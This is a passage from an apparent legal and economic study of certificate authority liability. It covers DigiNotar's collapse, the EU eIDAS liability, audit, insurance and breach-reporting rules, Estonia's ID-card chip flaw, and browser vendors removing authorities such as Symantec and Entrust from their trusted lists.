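One reading of the case is that DigiNotar suffered the greatest loss a company can. It collapsed within a month of its announcement, and other certificate authorities could see what had happened to it. Tony de Bos, a co-founder who had sold his share to VASCO, told Computable that DigiNotar did not have to go under.

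DigiNotar went bankrupt because browser makers, the government and OPTA stopped accepting its certificates. Damages did not cause the bankruptcy, so it is weak evidence about liability. A company that loses everything also loses the same amount whether the harm is €5 million or €500 million. Browser makers have also been reluctant to stop accepting certificates from authorities with many more customers.

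The threat of losing its business can also encourage a certificate authority to hide a breach. DigiNotar could expect to lose its business if it disclosed the breach, and to lose nothing if it revoked every false certificate before anyone noticed. Its six weeks of silence fit that incentive, but its employees' belief that they had solved the problem explains the silence equally well, and no public evidence shows which mattered more. Anyone designing a similar penalty would still have reason to add a separate punishment for failing to report a breach.

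DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, faced only mild consequences. Computerwoche's *DigiNotar certificate authority goes bankrupt* quotes a statement by VASCO's chief operating officer, Jan Valcke, stressing that the bankruptcy did not involve the company's main business. VASCO ended 2011 with $84 million in cash and a higher profit than the year before.

### What a small subsidiary had to lose

The other reading is that DigiNotar was far too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of damages gave it little reason to spend on security. VASCO's accounts support the first claim. At the time of the purchase, DigiNotar and its sister firm had about $2.6 million in equipment and current assets and $1.2 million in ordinary short-term debts. Leaving aside any insurance, that left $1.4 million for victims, or less than $5 for each internet address in the log.

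DigiNotar's value as a going concern was also modest. VASCO paid €3.7 million for the shares, and the firm's sales from January to its bankruptcy were only $1.8 million. These amounts limited what its owners stood to lose, apart from any damage to the rest of VASCO's business. The table uses them to show how far a precaution would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fatal breach to be worth its cost. The figures for the precautions and for the harm to outsiders are invented.

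| Yearly cost of the precaution | If only the owners' €3.7 million counts | If €50 million of harm to others counts |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | 1.4 percentage points | 0.1 points |
| €500,000 | 13.5 points | 1 point |

An owner counting only its own €3.7 million would almost never make the second investment, because it would have to cut the yearly risk by 13.5 percentage points, and hardly any firm's risk is that high to begin with. An owner that also counted the harm to outsiders might well make it. A separate network for each kind of certificate, monitored day and night by specialists, could cost as much as the second investment. Limited liability is a good explanation for the lack of protection on that scale.

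It explains DigiNotar's actual failings less well. Updating software, installing virus protection and choosing a strong password are cheap, and the owners' stake alone would have justified them if the owners had thought a break-in at all likely. Despite a specific warning, they may have underestimated the danger, or put off the work because the audits were going well and customers could not see the difference. Higher damages might have made them think harder about the danger, but so might an auditor who tested the network.

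Shavell's remedy for a firm that cannot pay is to make a richer party that controls it liable as well. VASCO was the obvious candidate, but it had owned DigiNotar for less than six months when the intruder got in, and the worst failings predated the purchase. Making VASCO liable would have mattered mainly at the sale, because a buyer that must compensate a subsidiary's victims has good reason to test the network before setting a price. VASCO instead relied on a guarantee from the sellers, which covered VASCO's own losses.

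## The eIDAS rules, 2012 to 2026: presumed fault, insurance and supervision

In June 2012, less than nine months after DigiNotar went bankrupt, the European Commission proposed a law that would have given its victims a better chance in court. The Commission had promised new rules on electronic signatures in 2010, before the break-in at DigiNotar, which happened while officials were preparing the text. The proposal became *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS. Its Article 13 replaced the 1999 directive's presumption of fault for issuers of qualified certificates.

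The new article covers every trust service provider, the EU's term for a firm that issues certificates or offers related services such as electronic seals and timestamps. A provider becomes "qualified" once it passes an audit and a national supervisor adds it to an official list. The rules on trust services took effect on 1 July 2016.

### How Article 13 took shape

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) would have made any provider that neglected its security duties pay for direct damage unless it proved that it had not been negligent. The same rule would have applied to a qualified provider that breached any requirement in the regulation. An ordinary seller of website certificates would therefore have had to disprove negligence, which the 1999 directive did not require.

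National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, were less keen. In July 2013 the country chairing their talks circulated a draft that limited the general security duty to qualified providers, as some governments had asked. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) also included a clause on limits of use and tied liability to national law. In the same paper, the chair asked governments whether other providers should be liable at all and, if so, whether only qualified providers should bear the reversed burden of proof, as some governments wanted.

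By contrast, the European Parliament's industry committee kept presumed fault for every provider and proposed that disputes should normally follow the law of the customer's country (European Parliament, 2013). The committee's 132 amendments never became law. Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission agreed a replacement, amendment 133, which the full Parliament adopted on 3 April 2014, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014).

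| Version | Who proves fault: ordinary provider | Who proves fault: qualified provider | Damage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | Provider | Provider | Direct damage |
| Parliament's committee, 2013 | Provider | Provider | Direct damage |
| Adopted text, 2014 | Claimant | Provider | Damage, as national law defines it |
| Amended text, 2024 | Claimant | Provider | Material and non-material damage |

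Victims lost the presumption of fault against ordinary providers, but they benefited from the removal of the word "direct". That word could have hurt claimants further down a chain, such as a bank that refunds a defrauded customer and then tries to recover the money from the issuer of the false certificate.

### What a claimant has to prove

Article 13 makes a provider liable for damage it causes "intentionally or negligently" to anyone by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation, even if the victim has no contract with the provider. Suppose again that a thief obtains a certificate for a bank's website and steals €50,000 from a customer. The customer must show that the CA broke one of its obligations, for instance by failing to check the applicant's identity, and that this caused the loss. If the CA is qualified, the court presumes it was at fault, and the CA must prove otherwise.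 If the CA is not qualified, the customer must also prove carelessness, mostly from records the CA holds.

The presumption covers only fault, so a customer can still lose at either of the first two steps, even against a qualified provider. The regulation helps a little by requiring qualified providers to keep records for use as evidence in court. A 2020 Spanish law requires them to keep these records for 15 years after a certificate or service ends (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020). Spanish law also makes a provider responsible to third parties for any work it delegates to other firms, including identity checks.

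A provider can limit its liability by limiting how people may use its service. It owes nothing for damage from uses beyond those limits if it told its customers in advance and third parties can recognise the limits. The preamble to the 2014 text explains that this lets providers and their insurers estimate the risk, and suggests that providers can make the limits recognisable by putting them in their terms and conditions. That is a low bar, since a shopper in 2010 could barely find these documents. The Commission had wanted to remove value limits from signature certificates because they "did not work in practice", but this clause lets providers bring them back. Article 13 sets no ceiling in euros, however, so a provider can owe the whole loss if people used its service within its limits.

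National law governs the rest, including what counts as damage or negligence and how a court handles the claim. Jos Dumortier notes in *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 on electronic identification and trust services* that when an EU regulation refers to national law, it can produce as many combinations of EU and national law as there are member states. This matters most for pure economic loss, the usual kind of loss from a false certificate. A victim could win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

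*Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) added a sentence to Article 13 that gives anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from a provider's infringement the right to seek compensation under EU and national law. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024) dates the new wording to 20 May 2024. Fault still seems to be required, because the article goes on to allocate the burden of proving intention or negligence. A claimant might argue otherwise, since the new sentence does not mention fault. The sentence probably matters most to people who lost privacy rather than money.

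### Audits, official lists and fines

Qualified providers must pay for an audit at least every 24 months, although the Commission had proposed one a year. They send the result to the national supervisory body within three working days. The supervisor can order further audits at any time, also at the provider's expense, and since 2024 it may send an observer to planned audits. An observer might have helped with DigiNotar, which PwC certified less than eight months before the break-in. But providers still pay the firms that inspect them, and the regulation does not guarantee that anyone will test the network's security by attacking it.

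Each country publishes a machine-readable list of its qualified providers, and a provider may not start selling a qualified service until it appears there. A provider that fails to fix a breach of the rules can lose its qualified status and its place on the list. The 2014 text allowed supervisors to withdraw the status, and the 2024 amendment requires them to do so where the extent, duration and consequences of the failure justify it. Ordinary providers need no advance approval, and supervisors generally look at them only after someone reports a problem. The EU also wanted browsers to rely on these lists for website certificates, but browser vendors opposed this.

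Both kinds of provider must report serious security breaches within 24 hours to the supervisor and to the identifiable people affected. For ordinary providers, the 24 hours run from when they learn of the breach. Under the 2024 text, they run from the incident for qualified providers, so one that discovers an intruder after a month has already broken the rule. This may be a drafting error, since the 2014 version counted from discovery for everyone. If courts took it literally, it would reward firms that detect intrusions quickly, but it would also give a firm that is already late another reason not to report the breach.

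Until 2024 the regulation required only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and left the amounts to each country. Spain halved its maximum fine in the 2020 law. Countries must now set the maximum fine for companies at no less than €5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Supervisors can still impose smaller fines.

The fine is based on the turnover of the provider's whole group, so a high-turnover parent company can raise the maximum. This partly applies Shavell's remedy for judgment-proof firms, although the turnover-based maximum exceeds €5 million only for groups with turnover above €500 million. A €5 million fine would have been more than VASCO had paid for DigiNotar's shares, but the money would have gone to the state and left less for victims.

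### Insurance

A qualified provider must hold sufficient financial resources, appropriate liability insurance, or both, in accordance with national law. The regulation sets no minimum amount. Spain requires at least €1.5 million in cover, plus €500,000 for each additional type of qualified service. A Spanish firm that issues certificates for signatures and for seals and also sells timestamps therefore needs €2.5 million in cover. It may offer a bank guarantee or a surety bond instead of insurance, and public bodies are exempt.

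Unlike Utah's 1995 formula, the Spanish minimum does not grow with the number of certificates. Firms that sell the same services need the same cover whether they have a thousand customers or a million, although one break-in could put all of a firm's customers at risk. The fixed sum is simple to check and affordable for a small provider, but it leaves the largest providers the least insured relative to the harm they could do. On Shavell's analysis, presumed fault can still make such a firm careful, but it does not compensate victims once the cover runs out.

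The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2530* (2025) closed two other gaps. Qualified providers must tell the supervisor about significant changes to their insurance or financial resources. They must also hold enough money or insurance for an orderly wind-down, even if they have to stop without warning. The wind-down includes revoking certificates or transferring them to another provider, and keeping records available. When DigiNotar collapsed, the Dutch state and DigiNotar's customers did most of this work.

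### The digital identity wallet

The 2024 amendments also created the European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that lets people store official proof of identity and documents such as diplomas, and show them to public bodies and companies. Every EU country must provide at least one wallet within 24 months of the technical rules taking effect, so the deadline is the end of 2026. A country can run the wallet itself, commission a company to run it or recognise a privately run wallet.

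The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der unionsrechtlichen Vorschriften über die Europäische Brieftasche* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), reached parliament only on 29 July 2026, with a warning that national legislation was urgently needed to meet the deadline. It leaves the choice among the three models to the digital ministry.

Wallet users get a weaker liability rule than people who rely on qualified certificates. The regulation applies Article 11, its rule for national electronic identity schemes, to wallets. This makes the country, the issuer of the identity and the operator of the online check each liable for damage they cause intentionally or negligently by failing to meet their own obligations. National law decides who must prove fault. The Parliament's committee had wanted countries and issuers to prove that they were not negligent, but the final text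 dropped this requirement.

Suppose a fraudster in one country obtains a wallet in another person's name and uses it to borrow €20,000 from a bank in a second country. If the fraudster used the wallet only for identification, the bank's claim falls under Article 11, and it may have to prove that the state or the issuer was careless. If the fraudster also signed the loan contract in the app with a qualified signature, the bank could also sue the provider that issued the signature certificate. Article 13 covers that provider, so the court would presume that it was at fault. The wallet lets people create qualified signatures free of charge, so both rules may often apply to a single transaction.

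Article 11 covers only cross-border transactions, and it is unclear whether that restriction also applies to wallets. If it does, a bank in the same country as the wallet would have to rely on ordinary national law. Article 11 also defines liability by reference to duties in Article 7, but the regulation exempts wallets from Article 7. A court would presumably apply the similar duties in the wallet rules, though a defendant could dispute this.

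The regulation applies most of qualified providers' obligations to wallet providers, but not the duty to hold funds or liability insurance. The exemption makes sense for a state, which can pay from taxes. But a small private company running a recognised wallet could be as unable to pay as DigiNotar was, unless national law requires it to have cover.

### Applying Article 13 to DigiNotar

If DigiNotar's break-in happened today, Article 13 would help several of the people who had no useful claim in 2011. The regulation covers website certificates and protects "any natural or legal person", which does not exclude people in Iran.

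Article 13 is ambiguous about whether claimants would have to prove fault. It presumes the fault of a "qualified trust service provider", and a firm qualifies by providing at least one qualified service. DigiNotar sold qualified signature certificates, so read literally, the presumption would also cover its ordinary website certificates. A defendant would reply that the presumption should apply only to the firm's qualified services. The literal reading is better for deterrence, because a firm like DigiNotar that runs both products on one network cannot secure one and neglect the other.

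DigiNotar's failure to report the false certificates promptly would be the easiest breach to prove. Its staff found them on 19 July 2011, but the company made no public announcement until 30 August. A 24-hour rule would have required a report to the supervisor by 20 July, before the August attacks on Google users in Iran. That report would not have named the Google certificate, which staff had missed, but it might have led browser makers to stop trusting DigiNotar before anyone used that certificate.

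| Claimant | Position in 2011 | What Article 13 adds | What could still defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google users in Iran | The EU's presumption of fault did not cover website certificates | A right to seek compensation, including for lost privacy | Proof that the attacker intercepted their own traffic |
| Google and other impersonated sites | No contract with DigiNotar | A claim without a contract | National limits on pure economic loss |
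| Notaries and bailiffs | Claims against a bankrupt estate | Presumed fault for their qualified certificates | Limits on use, and the bankruptcy |
| The Dutch state | Customer of a bankrupt firm | A possible claim for its emergency work | Whether national law treats that work as damage |
| VASCO | A guarantee from the previous owners | Nothing | Not applicable |

Notaries and bailiffs would gain the most legally, because they could identify the certificates they had lost and show what it cost to replace them. The Iranian users would also gain a legal right, but few of them could use it.

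Even claimants who won would collect little. If DigiNotar had held Spain's basic minimum insurance of €1.5 million, the policy would have paid about €5 for each of the 298,140 internet addresses in its log, before any claims from Google, the notaries and the Dutch state. The insurance would have roughly doubled what victims could collect from the firm's other assets, but the total would still have been trivial compared with the harm.

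### Evidence of an effect

Around the time the trust service rules took effect, Dumortier was unsure whether eIDAS would have a tangible effect on online transactions in Europe. The regulation's effect on security is even harder to measure. National supervisors summarize breach reports for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but a rising number of reports could mean more breaches, better detection or more honest providers. The reporting duty and the liability rule also took effect together, so their effects are difficult to separate.

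Court cases are an unreliable guide too, because the article makes lawsuits unlikely. A victim must trace a loss to a particular provider and show which obligation it broke, and may then find that the provider's terms limited how the service could be used. A provider that has clearly failed also has good reason to settle quietly, since a public judgment could get it removed from the official list. A provider that might have to prove its own care may still keep better records and follow its procedures. If so, the effect would be largest on the things it can document in court, and Anderson's account of British banks suggests that these are not always the things that stop thieves.

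### Estonia's identity cards and the claim against the supplier

The Estonian case involved a different part of the chain, the firms that supply trust providers. Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services and sign documents. On 30 August 2017, an international team of researchers warned the country's Information System Authority (RIA) about a flaw in the chips of cards issued since October 2014, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*. In principle, the flaw allowed someone to work out a card's secret key from its public key.

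The state began updating the cards on 31 October, ran into technical problems and then blocked the certificates of the cards still at risk. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* reports 760,000 cards with suspended certificates and 494,000 renewed cards. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas said in a statement on id.ee that the government knew of no identity theft.

The security company Gemalto supplied Estonia's cards, and Infineon made the chips inside them. Global Voices reported that all the chipsets Infineon made in that period presumably had the same flaw, so the flaw came from Gemalto's own supplier. Article 13 was in force but did not apply to either company in this role, because the regulation treats cards and chips as products that trust services use, and making them is not a trust service.

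A cardholder who had lost money could have sued the firm that issued the card's certificates. The firm would have had a good defence even if the court had presumed it to be at fault, because the flaw was in another company's chip and had gone unnoticed for almost three years. Presumed fault thus leaves the loss with the victim when a supplier causes the failure and the certificate issuer has been careful. Strict liability would have made the issuer pay and left it to recover the money from its supplier.

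The Estonian police, who issue the cards, instead had a contract with Gemalto and claimed separately for each breach. For the 2017 flaw, ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise* put the state's claim at €1.5 million, about €2 for each suspended card. A different fault came to light in May 2018. A card's secret key should never exist outside its chip, but Gemalto had generated the keys of more than 74,000 cards elsewhere, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. In late September the police sued over this for €152 million, or about €2,050 per card.

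The number of people at risk cannot explain the gap between the two claims, since the 2017 flaw affected about ten times as many cards but led to the smaller claim. The larger claim was for a contractual penalty, which a claimant can generally collect without proving its losses. The police also had stronger evidence of blame. In ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*, Krista Aas, a deputy head of the police board, cited an analysis by the software company Cybernetica and said the breach could only have happened with the supplier's "knowledge and deliberate action".

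Gemalto (2018) said it was surprised that the police had broken off settlement talks and denied responsibility for the breakdown. It called the €152 million claim disproportionate, as ERR News' *Gemalto* reported, and later went to court itself. According to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*, the head of Gemalto's Estonian subsidiary claimed to have tried to warn the authorities about the flaw in summer 2017, which Ratas and a former president strongly denied.

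Any delay by the state could have reduced what it recovered, because a buyer that ignores a warning shares the blame. Postimees' *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* predicted that the police would write off much of a separate €20 million claim. The amounts claimed in these lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to what a supplier ends up paying.

The contract gave the state, but not cardholders, more leverage than Article 13 would have. Cardholders got free warranty replacements for certain cards that failed the security requirements, according to id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, but any penalty would have gone to the state.

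Estonia replaced Gemalto as its card supplier. But Thales, which now owns Gemalto, is supplying the country's new cards under an eight-year agreement, according to Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*.

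## Browser vendors and public logs, 2011 to 2026: removal from the trusted list as a penalty

Estonia could punish its card supplier by switching to another. Browser vendors can impose a harsher penalty on a certificate authority, because websites have no use for certificates that browsers reject. DigiNotar went bankrupt within three weeks of announcing its breach, after browsers stopped accepting its certificates.

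Few people expected browsers to remove a large authority. Hackers also broke into Comodo and VeriSign, and both stayed on the trusted lists. Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues noted in *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain* that bigger authorities suffered much less after a breach. By 2014 some argued that they were too big to remove. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo had issued about three-quarters of the certificates on the public web, and one GoDaddy signing certificate had been used to sign 26% of all certificates valid in March 2013. A browser that rejected it would have shown warnings on about a quarter of encrypted sites. On this view, buyers had good reason to choose a large authority even if it was no more secure, since its certificates were more likely to keep working after a failure.

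### How an authority gets on the list and stays there

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, the rules and staff through which they choose the certificate authorities their software trusts. An applicant to Mozilla files its documents in a database that several vendors share. The applicant must show that auditors watched it create its signing keys within the past five years and that audits have covered those keys without a gap since. A public discussion follows, which lasts six weeks according to *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026). Mozilla charges no fee and does not have to explain its decision.

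Once admitted, an authority must pass a full audit every year and publicly report every breach of the rules, however small. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt's *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* (2026) reported that the non-profit issuer had missed a deadline for adding a sentence to its own policy document promising to follow Google's policy.

Mozilla is adding a second audit report for periods that begin in July 2027 or later. The report must describe what the auditor tested and found, and Mozilla can ask to see it, but the certificate authority still hires the auditor.

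Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) lets the company act at its "sole discretion". Mozilla may remove a certificate "at any time and for any reason". Neither has to prove that anyone suffered a loss, and nobody receives compensation. The penalty is the loss of customers, who can easily switch because other authorities sell an equivalent product.

### Certificate Transparency

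A vendor can punish only what it knows about. In 2011 the world learned of DigiNotar's false Google certificate because one user in Iran happened to see a warning. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that works like this:

1. The authority drafts a certificate and sends the draft, called a precertificate, to a public log.
2. The log's server returns a signed and dated receipt.
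3. The authority includes receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks for receipts from logs it recognises and shows a warning if they are missing.
5. Website owners, or firms working for them, search the logs for certificates in their names that they never ordered.

A log operator cannot delete an entry without detection. The server computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the final fingerprint. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves the number of fingerprints.

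Chrome began requiring receipts for extended-validation certificates in 2015 and for all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed in October 2018, but Firefox did not enforce the rule on desktop computers until version 135, in early 2025, according to a thread on Mozilla's *dev security policy* list. Before June 2026 an authority could issue an unlogged certificate, but browsers would warn about it, according to Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* (2026). Google now requires authorities to log every draft before issuing the certificate. Mozilla treats a faulty draft as a violation even if the authority never issued the finished certificate.

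In 2015 a subsidiary of Symantec, then the largest certificate authority, issued certificates for google.com without permission, and Google found one of them in a public log. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-monitoring business, found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec's GeoTrust and Thawte brands had wrongly issued more than 100 certificates, including some for example.com.

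Someone still has to check the public logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service run by the internet company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare's own monitoring missed them until September 2025. Microsoft trusted Fina, although Chrome and Firefox did not.

### Symantec, 2017 to 2018

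Google's investigation of Symantec began with 127 suspect certificates and grew to at least 30,000, issued over several years, according to the Google text reproduced in ma.ttias.be's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. Symantec objected that only the 127 were faulty and that no consumer had suffered harm. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) makes the more serious charge that Symantec let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, although it had known for some time that their security was deficient.

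In March 2017 Google proposed shortening, release by release, the maximum lifetime that Chrome would accept for a Symantec certificate, openly weighing the security risk against the risk of breaking websites. The final plan in July was "significantly milder" (Böck, 2017, *Symantec sells certificate business to DigiCert*). From April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates issued before June 2016, and from October 2018 it would reject all others from Symantec's old systems. Customers therefore had almost 9 months to replace the older certificates and almost 15 to replace the rest. Chrome had required logging for all new Symantec certificates since June 2016, so the older ones were more likely to include some that no outsider had seen.

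Symantec sold its certificate business before either date. Symantec (2017) announced that it would receive about $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares. The sale closed on 31 October 2017, and DigiCert took over issuing certificates for Symantec's customers.

The 2014 argument was wrong that vendors could not remove a market leader, but right that size would reduce the penalty. Symantec got time to find a buyer. In 2010 it had paid about $1.28 billion for VeriSign's identity and authentication business, which made up much of what it later sold, so selling for $950 million and shares does not look ruinous. Nobody can say what the business would have sold for without the threat of removal.

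### Entrust, 2024

Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, lost its place on the trusted list over much smaller faults. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) reports that about 26,668 of its extended-validation certificates lacked a required link to its policy document. Entrust at first kept issuing certificates without the link. It argued that the omission had no effect on security and that replacing the certificates would hurt customers, and it proposed changing the rule instead. The rules gave it five days to revoke the certificates, but by 1 May 2024 it had revoked 55%.

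In a message to its community that month, Mozilla gave its preliminary view that the faults were relatively minor and that Entrust's response had made them much worse. Entrust had also broken promises it made after similar incidents in 2020. On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates. Google eventually set the cut-off at 11 November, and Mozilla followed with a cut-off of 30 November. Ben Wilson, who manages Mozilla's list, wrote that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from the broken ones (Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*).

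Existing Entrust certificates kept working until they expired. Chrome distinguished old certificates from new ones by the dates on their log receipts, which an authority cannot fake by backdating a certificate. WoSign, a Chinese authority that browsers had dropped earlier, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on a weak algorithm.

Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024). Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to issue the certificates while Entrust continued to vet applicants. On 29 January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo for an undisclosed sum (Entrust, 2025).

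### Removals in 2025 and 2026

On 30 May 2025 Google gave Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary two months' notice. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures and unmet promises but does not list them.

Since 15 June 2026, Google has required the signing certificates beneath any key on Chrome's list to be for websites only. The Spanish certificate authority Firmaprofesional broke this rule because it had seven for other purposes, such as timestamps. Its representative reported that the company had twice confirmed that it understood the policy and had left three other messages from Google unanswered (clopez, 2026, *Firmaprofesional*). On 10 July, Google set a cut-off of 30 September. Firmaprofesional accepted this, moved its website certificates to DigiCert by the end of August and said it would ask to leave the browser lists.

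One critic in that public thread objected that Firmaprofesional was letting the violation "time out", with all seven certificates still valid. Removal is a weak penalty for a firm that has already decided to leave, because it has little more to lose, much like a judgment-proof firm facing a lawsuit. Google foresaw the problem in 2025, when it threatened the two departing authorities with faster removal if they stopped following the rules.

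The table gives Chrome's timetable in each case.

| Authority | Notice | Cut-off for new certificates | Existing certificates | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | July 2017 | 1 December 2017 | Rejected in April or October 2018 | Sold to DigiCert for about $950 million and 30% of its shares |
| Entrust | 27 June 2024 | 11 November 2024 | Valid until expiry | Sold to Sectigo, price undisclosed |
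| Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock | 30 May 2025 | 31 July 2025 | Valid until expiry | Lost Chrome's trust for new certificates from the affected roots |
| Firmaprofesional | 10 July 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Valid until expiry | Website certificates now issued through DigiCert |

Some removals are not penalties. Chrome was also due to phase out three of DigiCert's own roots in July 2026 under the rule about separate keys, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026).

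### What changed authorities' conduct

The best measurement of certificate errors comes from *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar et al., 2018), which used an automated checker on certificates that browsers trusted. It found errors in only 0.02% of those issued in 2017, down sharply from 2012. A few large authorities accounted for most of the improvement, while many small ones kept making mistakes.

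Legal liability is the least likely cause. Certificate authorities disclaimed it for website certificates throughout the period, and the presumption of fault in Article 13 of eIDAS, which took effect only in 2016, covers qualified providers. Symantec's removal and Chrome's rule that every new certificate must be logged both came too late to explain the fall, although logging and public scrutiny had begun earlier. Automation probably explains much of the fall, because software that formats certificates correctly can do so millions of times. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates without human involvement, opened to the public in December 2015 and grew very fast.

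The 0.02% figure also covers only errors that a program can detect in the certificate itself, such as a missing field. It does not measure how often authorities issue certificates to impostors, which is the failure that costs people money. A log can show that a certificate exists, but usually only the domain owner knows whether it is genuine.

Later figures are counts of incidents. Mozilla (2024) charted 79 open incidents for October 2023 to February 2024 and 136 for January to May 2024. The periods overlap and differ in length, and certificate authorities report their own faults, so a rise may reflect more candid reporting. In October 2025, 31 of the entries were audit findings at two authorities (Mozilla, 2025).

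The threat of removal did not deter everyone. Entrust had seen browsers remove Symantec and still broke the promises it made in 2020. Revoking certificates on time annoys paying customers immediately, while removal is uncertain and would come later. But the authorities that the threat did deter do not appear among the cases.

In March 2020, Let's Encrypt had to revoke millions of certificates because of a software fault. It revoked 1,706,505 by the deadline and delayed revoking about a million others, many of them still in use, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*. Let's Encrypt stayed on the browsers' trusted lists. Vendors seem to punish a bad response more than the original fault, which gives a certificate authority a reason to disclose its faults. DigiNotar had no such reason, because it could expect to lose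 everything by disclosing its breach.

The evidence suggests that neither public disclosure nor the power to remove an authority would have achieved much alone. Logs and reports made faults visible, and browser vendors could respond by removing the authority. Symantec was not removed when its faulty 2015 certificates were discovered, and before the logs existed, vendors had little to act on.

### Who checks the browser vendors?

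Google and Mozilla were not elected to this role. A certificate authority can appeal a Mozilla decision to Mozilla's own committee, whereas DigiNotar's trustee could challenge the Dutch regulator in court. Google also issues certificates itself. In sahsanu's thread *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a forum user asked in 2017 whether that explained Google's severity towards Symantec, and another answered that Symantec had broken the rules. Mozilla, which does not sell certificates, also acted against both Symantec and Entrust, which weakens the suspicion that Google's certificate business was the motive.

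The vendors also bear little of the cost of removal. Symantec's customers, for example, had to replace their certificates. The Entrust cut-off reached further than intended because many Linux programs reuse Mozilla's list, as Ayer (2024) warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*. If a vendor removed an authority by mistake, the affected sites would have no obvious claim against the vendor.

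Removal also concentrates the market. Symantec's business went to DigiCert, and Entrust's went to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, so each departure makes some remaining authority harder to remove. Google is mainly responding by making it easier to switch authorities. From March 2027, every authority on its list must support automatic issuance and renewal. The maximum lifetime of a certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in 2029, so a phased removal will then take weeks instead of a year.

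### The dispute over Article 45

The EU wanted a public check on this power. Under Article 45 of eIDAS, as amended in 2024, browsers must recognise qualified website certificates and display the owner's verified identity. The argument for the rule is that a European firm approved by its supervisor should not lose its market because an American company has changed its policy, and that visitors should be able to see who runs a site.

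In November 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against the draft eIDAS revision. Any authority on a browser's list can vouch for any site, so forcing browsers to accept every provider approved by any of 27 governments would make the whole system only as safe as the least careful of them. A government could also use a compliant provider to intercept traffic. The draft also barred mandatory requirements beyond the EU's own, which the researchers feared would stop browsers from requiring public logs.

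The final text keeps that ban but adds two safeguards. Its preamble says browsers remain free to protect encryption and check domain names as they think best. Article 45a lets a vendor take precautions against particular certificates when it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or loss of integrity. The vendor must notify the Commission and the supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the vendor to end the precautions.

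Removing DigiNotar would easily meet that test. Removing an EU firm that behaved like Entrust might not, since a missing link and slow revocations are not obviously a breach of security. The vendor would also be relying more on a pattern of conduct than on any one certificate. Google wrote in its 2025 notice that the conduct of Netlock, an EU firm, and Chunghwa represented "a loss of integrity". That is close to the regulation's wording, though it may be a coincidence.

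The researchers have the stronger case on encryption. DigiNotar's supervisor and auditor both missed its weak network, while browser vendors acted within days of learning about the false Google certificate. The EU has a better case on identity and fair procedure. Encryption and identity can be separated if a site uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and a linked qualified certificate to supply the owner's name. A browser could then drop a careless authority from its list without overruling a government about who owns a website.

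## Payment fraud rules, 2018 to 2026: splitting losses between banks, telecoms and platforms

Browser vendors can punish a careless certificate authority, but this doesn't compensate the people it harmed. Recent payment fraud rules give the customer a refund and specify which firm has to fund it, in the hope that the cost will push that firm to prevent further fraud. Since 2018, lawmakers and regulators have tried placing this cost on the customer's bank, the thief's bank, telecom firms and online platforms.

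### Payments the customer never authorised

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which countries had to apply from January 2018, covers payments that a thief makes without the customer's consent. The customer's bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day. The customer can owe up to €50 if the thief used a lost or stolen card, and the whole loss if the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent.

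The directive also requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. Customers must prove who they are with two of the following: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication code works only for that amount and that recipient. These requirements took effect in September 2019, although regulators extended the deadline for online card payments to the end of 2020.

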